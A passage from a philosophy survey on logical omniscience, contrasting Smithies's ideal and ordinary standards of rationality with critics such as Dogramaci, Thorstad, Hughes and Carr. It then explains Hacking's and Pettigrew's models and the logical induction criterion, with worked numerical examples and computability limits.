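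He borrows an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. It would be best to accept and finish on time, second best to decline, and worst to accept and never finish. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0, and that he has a 20% chance of finishing if he accepts. Accepting is then worth 2 on average, so he should decline. The rule "accept and finish" would give the best result if he managed to follow it, but "decline" is the better rule for him to attempt.

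Smithies applies this to the pilot who receives a misleading warning of hypoxia. Ideal standards concern the rule that is best to follow, which is to believe whatever the evidence supports. Here that means continuing to believe that there is enough fuel. Ordinary standards concern the rule that is best to try to follow, and a pilot who has reason to think that his judgment is impaired would do better to try to follow a different rule and suspend judgment.

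Smithies says that a pilot's stubborn belief is unjustified even when it is true. He does not appeal to the risk of being wrong, because the risk of a false belief when the warning is accurate might be balanced by the chance of a true one when it is misleading. His argument is that a pilot who would ignore any warning never knew that he had enough fuel, even before the instrument failed, whereas a pilot who would heed a warning did know until the warning came. This is a good reason to be someone who heeds warnings, but a weaker reason for the pilot to suspend judgment once the warning has arrived, since Smithies thinks that suspending judgment also departs from what the evidence supports. Smithies has to hold that believing the right thing stubbornly is worse than not believing it at all, and he offers little argument for that ranking.

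In a *Book Symposium* on the 2019 book, Raleigh asks about an agent who switches between being ideal and non-ideal without any sign she could detect. Smithies holds that ideal and non-ideal agents should respond differently to misleading warnings, and that people cannot tell by introspection which kind they are. It seems to follow that this agent should be certain of a theorem at noon and doubtful at one o'clock, with no way of knowing that anything has changed.

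The distinction between following a rule and trying to follow it suggests an answer. Which rule is best to try to follow depends on a person's evidence about her limits, and this agent's evidence is the same at noon and at one. By ordinary standards, she should therefore doubt the theorem at both times, and she doesn't need to know which kind of agent she is. Awkwardly, those standards also require doubt from someone who is in fact ideal. If she stays certain at noon, she is perfectly rational by ideal standards but open to criticism by ordinary ones, which Smithies thinks are the only standards we may hold people responsible for meeting.

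### Whether human limits count

Raleigh also wonders whether people who lose track of a complicated, changing experience are less than rational, or whether limited attention is more like poor eyesight. One can ask the same about slow reasoning and a bad memory. Several philosophers have answered that shortcomings like these are not failures of rationality, and some also deny that perfect rationality includes logical omniscience.

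Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, begins by dismissing a popular argument from accuracy, published by James Joyce in 1998, that anyone with incoherent credences could have had more accurate ones. On the squared measure used earlier for the list of theorems, where lower is better, someone with credence 0.6 in both P and not-P scores 0.52 whichever is true, while credence 0.5 in both would score 0.50. Similarly, credence 0.9 in a theorem is sure to score 0.01, and credence 1 to score 0. Dogramaci accepts the mathematics but denies that it shows what rationality requires. A person who knows of no proof of Fermat's last theorem would be irrational to believe it, even though the belief would be accurate. Smithies can accept this, since he says much the same about people who guess theorems correctly.

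Smithies and Dogramaci disagree about what perfect rationality includes. Smithies assumes that a perfectly rational person believes whatever she has sufficient reason to believe. Dogramaci objects that sufficient reason may permit a belief without requiring it. He follows Gilbert Harman, who advised people not to clutter their minds with useless conclusions, such as that either birds fly or the moon is cheese. In Dogramaci's view, people must draw a conclusion only if they are, or ought to be, interested in it and it is either a simple consequence of what they know or one that they recognize. This explains why Kelly, in Christensen's example, ought to conclude that she is in danger from the bear, without implying that she ought to work out every theorem. Dogramaci says that "Calculate faster!" is not a norm of rationality, and that a person could obey every such norm and still be slow.

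The point about clutter is right, but Smithies can accept it by restating his requirement. As Titelbaum observed, the requirement can be that people be certain of a logical truth if they have any attitude to it, so people with no interest in a theorem need have no attitude to it. Smithies and Dogramaci disagree instead about someone who cares a great deal whether Fermat's theorem is true, has no proof, and gives it a credence of 0.7. Smithies says she falls short of perfect rationality, and Dogramaci says she need not.

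Dogramaci admits that if every simple step were compulsory, the whole proof would be too, because a long enough chain of simple steps leads to any consequence in first-order logic. He avoids this result by making a step compulsory only for someone who is interested in it, and someone who cares about the theorem may not care about the hundreds of intermediate results. This works as long as she doesn't know which of those results matter, and she usually doesn't know until she has found the proof. His view therefore explains, as Talbott's rule about short deductions did not, why each step can be compulsory for someone interested in it while the whole proof is not.

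Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, defends bounded rationality, the approach that sets standards for thinkers with limited abilities, time and resources. He points out that nobody has to lift a five-ton boulder by hand, and that it can be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train. He thinks the limits of our thinking, and the time and effort it takes, matter in the same way. It can be rational to use a quick rule of thumb that ignores some of the evidence, because a more careful method would take more effort than it is worth. Sometimes the simple rule is also more accurate, since complicated rules can overfit noise in the data.

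Thorstad distinguishes two ways of understanding this approach. It may describe a kind of rationality that exists alongside the ideal kind, in which case he and Smithies are answering different questions and can both be right. Or there may be only one kind of rationality, which takes human limits into account, in which case Smithies is wrong. Thorstad leans toward the second view, but he says he isn't arguing against the need for ideal standards. His comparisons with boulders and trains show that it would be unreasonable to demand omniscience of people, but they don't rule out ideal standards. Smithies agrees that the demand would be unreasonable, and he has ordinary standards for what can be demanded of people.

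Greco's *Humility and Complexity* (2025) also addresses a different question. Some philosophers model intellectual humility as never giving a coherent hypothesis a probability of zero. Greco objects that only a logically omniscient agent could follow this rule, while human humility involves recognizing that we are not such agents. He leaves open whether the rule suits ideal thinkers.

Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, disagrees with Smithies more directly. He imagines a thinker called SuperMind who effortlessly proves an extremely difficult theorem. SuperMind should believe the theorem, but Hughes, who would only be guessing, should suspend judgment. Smithies could accept all of this, but Hughes also denies that he is any less rational than SuperMind. He compares himself to a person with bad eyesight who declines to say how many fingers the optician is holding up, and who is no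 less rational than someone who can see them. In his view, people should believe something if they can form a reliable belief about it, and otherwise suspend judgment.

This rule casts doubt on one of Smithies's arguments from 2015. Smithies used patients who cannot give up their delusions to show that inability is no excuse. Hughes agrees that people are irrational if they cannot help forming beliefs in an unreliable way, but he holds that rationality never requires a belief that someone is unable to form reliably. So inability excuses people for lacking a belief, though not for having a bad one. Deluded patients have bad beliefs, whereas people who are unsure of a theorem mostly lack good ones. If Hughes is right, one can call the delusions irrational without accepting that ignorance of logic is irrational too. (He discusses only belief and suspension of judgment, so he would have to extend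 the rule to cover a credence of, say, 0.7.)

Hughes describes a character, Morris, who believes "P and Q" but is unable to infer P from it, so he suspends judgment about P. Hughes says that Morris is perfectly rational, and that readers who think otherwise are projecting their own abilities onto him. This implies that nobody could be more rational than Morris about P, which is hard to accept. It would be unfair to blame Morris, but he already has all the information he needs, and his inability to see that P is true is a defect in his thinking. Someone who thinks that Morris falls short, through no fault of his own, has accepted the kind of ideal that Smithies defends, though not yet one that extends to every logical truth.

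Hughes and Thorstad both respond to Carr (2022), who defends ideal standards in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* She argues that ideal and non-ideal standards rank belief states in the same way and differ only in which of a person's limitations they hold fixed. Similarly, a library may require readers to return books on time and to pay a fine if they are late. These rules don't conflict, because the 
second takes the lateness as given. On her view, people ought to be logically omniscient and, given that they can't be, ought to do something else. This makes Smithies's two standards look more like a single standard applied to different circumstances than like two meanings of "rational".

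Carr goes further than Smithies in favoring the ideal. She argues that non-ideal standards are partly conventional, because people have to choose which limitations to excuse. We excuse a small memory and slow reasoning but not delusions or an inflated opinion of one's own driving, and she finds no principled line between the two groups. Thorstad proposes one, which is to excuse only the fixed architecture of the mind, such as the capacity of working memory, and not the particular ways of reasoning it makes possible. Hughes thinks Carr has grouped the cases wrongly, since a slow reasoner who guesses is irrational and a biased one who suspends judgment because of the bias is not. Both proposals are plausible enough to cast doubt on Carr's claim that non-ideal standards are partly conventional. But there could still be ideal standards even if non-ideal ones are just as objective.

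She also gives a new reason why the ideal should not include knowledge of every fact. Suppose it will rain tomorrow and you are unsure whether it will. If you came to believe both of these truths, you would no longer be unsure, so one of your beliefs would be false. No one can therefore satisfy a rule that requires believing everything that is actually true. Logical truths don't cause this problem, because they stay true whatever anyone believes. But Foley could also avoid it by leaving facts about one's own beliefs out of the rule, which would still require a true belief about the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

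Carr's defense helps Smithies most against critics who appeal to human limits. It does little against Skipper, whose Dr. Smart has no such limits. It is still an open question whether a reasoner without cognitive limits should be certain of a theorem when she has good evidence that her proof of it is faulty.

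## Models of agents that are uncertain about logic, from 1967 to logical induction

Smithies allows that someone who has checked a proof three times may reasonably be less than certain of the theorem, but he does not say how much less. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to find rules for how confident one should be under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already accepts.

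### What a person has not ruled out

Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, published in 1967, starts from a bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply with the probability axioms, the bettor would have to calculate the digit, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A guess wins $1 on average and a correct calculation wins $10, so calculating is worthwhile only if it costs less than $9.

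Under the Dutch book argument, credences are irrational if they lead to a loss in every logically possible case. Hacking's remedy is to also count the cases that the person has not yet ruled out, even if they are in fact contradictory. If someone sells a ticket on a ten-page tautology and has not ruled out that the formula is false, there is a case, as far as she can tell, in which she keeps the money, so the argument no longer shows that she is irrational.

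In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber gave a different reason for wanting a theory of logical learning. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein found that general relativity entails the shift, this counted strongly in favor of the theory. Yet evidence that already has credence 1 cannot raise the credence of anything, and a logically omniscient physicist would never have needed to discover the entailment. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned a logical fact, "the theory entails the shift", which until then had a credence below 1. For example, suppose the theory starts with credence 0.2, and the entailment has probability 0.6 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. Learning of the entailment then raises the credence in the theory to 0.12 / (0.12 +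 0.08), or 0.6.

Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that this approach cannot solve the problem and that ordinary probability theory already has a solution. If he is right, Mercury's orbit is no reason to give up logical omniscience, but defenders of logical omniscience still have to answer Hacking's bet.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops Hacking's idea furthest. Suppose a person has credences in A, B and C, and has not noticed that C is "A or B". She has eight combinations of true and false to consider, and any credences are permissible, even 0.6 in A and 0.3 in C. Once she notices this, four combinations remain. Her credence in C must then be at least as high as her credence in A and in B, and no higher than their sum. If she then proves that A and B cannot both be true, three combinations remain, and her credence in C must equal the sum.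 So the third probability axiom applies to her only once she has noticed the incompatibility.

Pettigrew uses a theorem of I. J. Good's to argue that this doesn't excuse people who never bother to reason. According to the theorem, a person should always expect free information to leave her decisions at least as good as before, and better if it might change her mind. Reasoning has a cost, so she ought to do it when the expected gain is greater, as with a calculation that costs less than $9 in Hacking's bet. A logic teacher who doubts an elementary law is therefore irrational, since she could check it in a few seconds, but a first-year student with the same doubt may not be. Pettigrew also gives a version of Good's result for gains in accuracy, which covers theorems that don't affect any decision.

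A reasoner who could think without using any resources would have to work out every logical truth. She would not have to know every fact, because observing the world would still use resources. Pettigrew offers this as an alternative justification for Smithies's claim that perfect rationality excludes ignorance of logic but not ignorance of fact. However, the result depends on assuming that observation uses resources and thinking does not. By the same theorem, an agent who could also observe everything without using resources would have to be empirically omniscient. Foley could still ask why the ideal agent should have unlimited powers of thought but not of observation.

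Rules of Hacking's kind are also too permissive. They allow someone who knows only that a digit of pi is between 0 and 9 to give credence 0.91 to its being 7 and 0.01 to each of the other digits, for no reason. Her credences satisfy the rules because she has ruled out none of the ten cases and the credences add up to 1.

### How logical induction works

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a criterion that does exclude such credences, at least in the long run. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, and started from the case of a reasoner who knows a computer's program but has not had time to work out what it will print.

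In the model, a slow but reliable source of theorems publishes a longer list each day. On day *n*, it might list everything that has a proof of at most *n* characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.75 represents a credence of 0.75. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at these prices but may change them daily.

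The traders are programs that take the prices up to the present day as input and output how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Only efficiently computable traders count, meaning that the time a trader needs to compute its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. This condition deals with sentences such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below $0.50". Traders should buy this sentence below $0.50, where it is true, and sell it from $0.50 upward, where it is false. If they switched abruptly, no price would balance their orders, but if their demand falls gradually as the price rises, they neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

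A trader exploits the market if it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To check this, one values its holdings each day in every case that the listed theorems leave open. The trader exploits the market if these values have a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose "1 + 1 = 2" always costs $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader can never be down by more than $50, and each share bought after that adds $0.50. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved. If "P or Q" is a theorem but neither P nor Q is provable, ten shares of P at $0.20 and ten of Q at $0.30 cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every remaining case.

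A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. This definition weakens the Dutch book test, under which anyone who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can offer bets that guarantee the reasoner a loss.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces such prices. It combines the traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and looks for prices at which the supertrader does not want to trade. Suppose one trader wants 0.3 − *p* shares of a sentence at price *p*, where a negative number means selling, and another wants 0.5 − *p*. Together they want 0.8 − 2*p*, which is zero at a price of $0.40. If the supertrader would still be buying at $1, the price is $1, and nobody can profit by buying at that price. The real algorithm has to do this for many sentences at once and cap each trader's losses so that they do not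 cancel another trader's gains.

Several results follow from the criterion:

- The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept swinging from below $0.40 to above $0.60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- The limiting prices are coherent. Every theorem approaches 1 and every refutable sentence approaches 0. If a theorem stayed at $0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain $0.05 a share as often as it liked.
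- Confidence can come long before proof. Suppose a program can quickly write out an endless series of theorems that are hard to prove. The price of the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if its proof will not appear for another 2^*n* days.
- If no efficient strategy can find a pattern in a series of sentences, and a fraction *p* of them are true, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches *p*.

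Garrabrant and colleagues compare the third result to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced formulas faster than anyone could prove them. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy had good reason to believe the next one before checking it.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "ultimately impractical", since it uses computing time inefficiently and cannot choose which questions to work on. Their results describe what happens eventually but give no useful limit on how long it takes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) nonetheless presents logical induction as one way for a program that does not yet have a proof either way to estimate whether another program will cooperate.

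### Whether a far-off digit of pi is 7

Each sentence in a series says that a certain digit of pi is 7, and the digit's position grows so fast that by the fourth sentence it is a number too long to write out. The axioms of arithmetic settle every sentence, because a long enough calculation would give the digit. By Smithies's ideal standards, anyone who is certain of the axioms must therefore have credence 1 or 0 in each sentence.

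Suppose instead that the price on the day each sentence comes up is always $0.15. A trader can sell one share, wait for the calculation to finish, and then sell a share of whichever sentence has come up by then. If one digit in ten is a 7, a thousand sales bring in $150 and cost about $100. The average profit approaches $0.05 a sale, so the total grows without limit, while any early losses are limited. The trader must wait between sales because unsettled sales would otherwise pile up, and each could lose $0.85. If the price were always $0.05, a trader could profit similarly by buying. Only a price close to $0.10 prevents both strategies from working.

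This assumes that no efficient strategy can pick out a series of days on which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. If some quick test picked out days on which 30% of the digits were sevens, traders would use it and the price on those days would approach $0.30. When the calculation for a particular digit finishes, the price of the sentence about that digit goes to $0 or $1.

Talbott recommended a credence of 0.1 for the trillionth digit, and the same number follows from the general criterion for logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues don't discuss Smithies, but his list of theorems and anti-theorems is a similar case. If the list were infinite, with equal numbers of each and no efficient way to tell them apart, a logical inductor's prices would approach 0.5, the credence that Smithies recommends by ordinary standards. The two approaches therefore agree about what a limited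 thinker should do in these cases, but they differ over whether 0.1 and 0.5 are second-best substitutes for 1 and 0.

### Logical omniscience as a limit

A logical inductor's prices need not satisfy Smithies's ideal on any day. The logical induction algorithm's prices never satisfy it, because each day the algorithm gives price 0 to all but finitely many sentences, and so to infinitely many logical truths.

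Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program can compute coherent credences that give every theorem of Peano arithmetic credence 1, so a better algorithm would not remove the problem. If there were such a program, one could go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, adding either each sentence or its negation to a list so that the conjunction of everything on the list still had credence above 0. At least one of the two would always qualify, and the program could confirm this by calculating the credence precisely enough. The resulting list would be computable and consistent, would include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and would settle every arithmetical sentence, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

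The theorem applies to thinkers who accept arithmetic. Certainty about pure logic is easier to program, though the result is of little use. A program could assume that only one object exists, and check any claim about "all" or "some" by checking that object. It would have coherent credences and give credence 1 to every logical truth, but also to the claim that only one object exists. No program can give credence 1 to all the logical truths and nothing else. If one could, anybody could identify a formula that is not a logical truth by calculating its credence precisely enough to see that it was below 1, and first-order logic would be decidable.

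Smithies can reply, as he did to the feasibility objection, that an ideal need not be attainable. But these results do affect what kind of ideal it is. A computer that accepts arithmetic will fall short of the ideal thinker however fast it is and however much memory it has. She therefore can't be just a person with more time and a better memory, though Pettigrew describes her in similar terms, as having no limits on computation or storage.

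A computer can approach omniscience in the limit. For each logical truth, there is a day after which a logical inductor's price stays above 0.99, although the algorithm never prices all of them above 0.99 on the same day. Mercier and colleagues show that this is the best one can hope for, since a computation can converge to some coherent credences that are certain of every theorem. They take little comfort in this, writing that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile", because no one can tell at any stage how far the current estimate is from its limit.

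Reaching certainty about every theorem in the limit is weak support for Smithies's view that ordinary standards are approximations to ideal ones, because it's easy to do. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a program could give every sentence credence 0 until it found a proof, and then switch to 1. Its credences would approach the ideal ones for every theorem, but they would be terrible in the meantime. For example, it would give credence 0 to each of the ten possible values of a distant digit of pi. So eventual agreement with the ideal doesn't explain why 0.1 is a reasonable credence now.

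The limit also falls short of the wider ideal that attracts Smithies, which would cover everything that ideal reasoning could establish without observation. If no contradiction follows from Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, and the probability that a logical inductor based on its axioms gives the statement converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1. (The probabilities do approach 1 for weaker claims, such as that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than a trillion symbols.) Stronger axioms could prove the statement, but any consistent set of axioms that a program can list will leave other arithmetical truths unproved. Mercier and colleagues show that coherent credences that give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth can't be defined in the language of arithmetic. Such credences are therefore not the limit of any computation.

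Whether this is a problem for the wider ideal depends on how far ideal reasoning extends. If it could establish only some arithmetical truths, the ideal thinker may be unsure of the rest. If every arithmetical truth gives people conclusive reason to believe it, as Smithies says of logical truths, Skipper's objection to reasons that people cannot use becomes more serious. A theorem at least has a proof to be found, but some arithmetical truths may have no proof from any axioms that anyone has reason to accept. Anyone who counts second-order logic as logic faces this difficulty without extending the ideal, because every arithmetical truth follows from the second-order axioms of arithmetic.

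### Ordinary standards without an ideal ranking

Smithies's ordinary standard depends on ranking a person's options by ideal standards. The logical induction criterion doesn't rank credences by how close they are to ideal rationality, but it gives the same credences of 0.1 and 0.5.

The criterion requires payouts to depend on what is true or provable, but it doesn't require that certainty about theorems was rational all along. A defender of Smithies could object that it relies on the ideal without mentioning it: traders make money because shares in theorems pay $1, so credence 1 in every theorem is the standard against which the market loses. But that would be to confuse truth with rationality. A bookmaker pays out on the horse that wins, and we can judge the odds by who makes money from them without supposing that a perfectly rational person would have been certain of the winner before the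 race. So at least some standards for limited thinkers don't depend on an ideal ranking, although this doesn't show that the ideal is mistaken.

As a replacement for ordinary standards, the criterion has a serious defect, because it cannot be used to fault anyone's credences on a particular day, or even over a whole lifetime. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one when its prices are changed on finitely many days. One could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and the sequence would still meet the criterion. Smithies's ordinary standards are supposed to apply to a person's credences at particular times, since we hold people responsible for meeting them. His requirement of "good enough" reasoning is vague, but it at least applies to what a person thinks today. The restriction to efficient traders is also partly a matter of choice. Garrabrant and colleagues say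 that a stricter limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and the theory does not determine which limit suits a human being.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a test that does apply at a single moment. The test measures the incoherence of a language model's credences by the largest profit that a bettor with a fixed total stake could guarantee. If the model has credence 0.6 in both P and not-P, for example, a bettor limited to one share in total can guarantee a profit of $0.10. This test has the same weakness as Hacking's rules. Someone who gives credence 0.91 to one value for some digit of pi and 0.01 to each of the other nine offers no sure profit to a bettor who cannot calculate the digit. To judge those credences unreasonable at the time, we need something more, such as a view about how people should generalize from the digits they have already seen.

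Schwarz raises a different difficulty for models of human thinkers. He would like a model that does not treat everything as instantly accessible but also avoids assumptions about how the mind works, such as that it stores information as sentences, and he is not sure one exists. Logical induction comes close to assuming that information is stored as sentences, since it prices a sentence and its double negation separately, and the two prices may differ until traders bring them together.

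Logical induction also barely applies to Christensen's drug case. Its source of theorems never makes a mistake, and once a theorem is on the list, the model counts only cases in which it is true. It describes the uncertainty of someone waiting for a proof, but Christensen already had a proof and doubted whether he had checked it properly.
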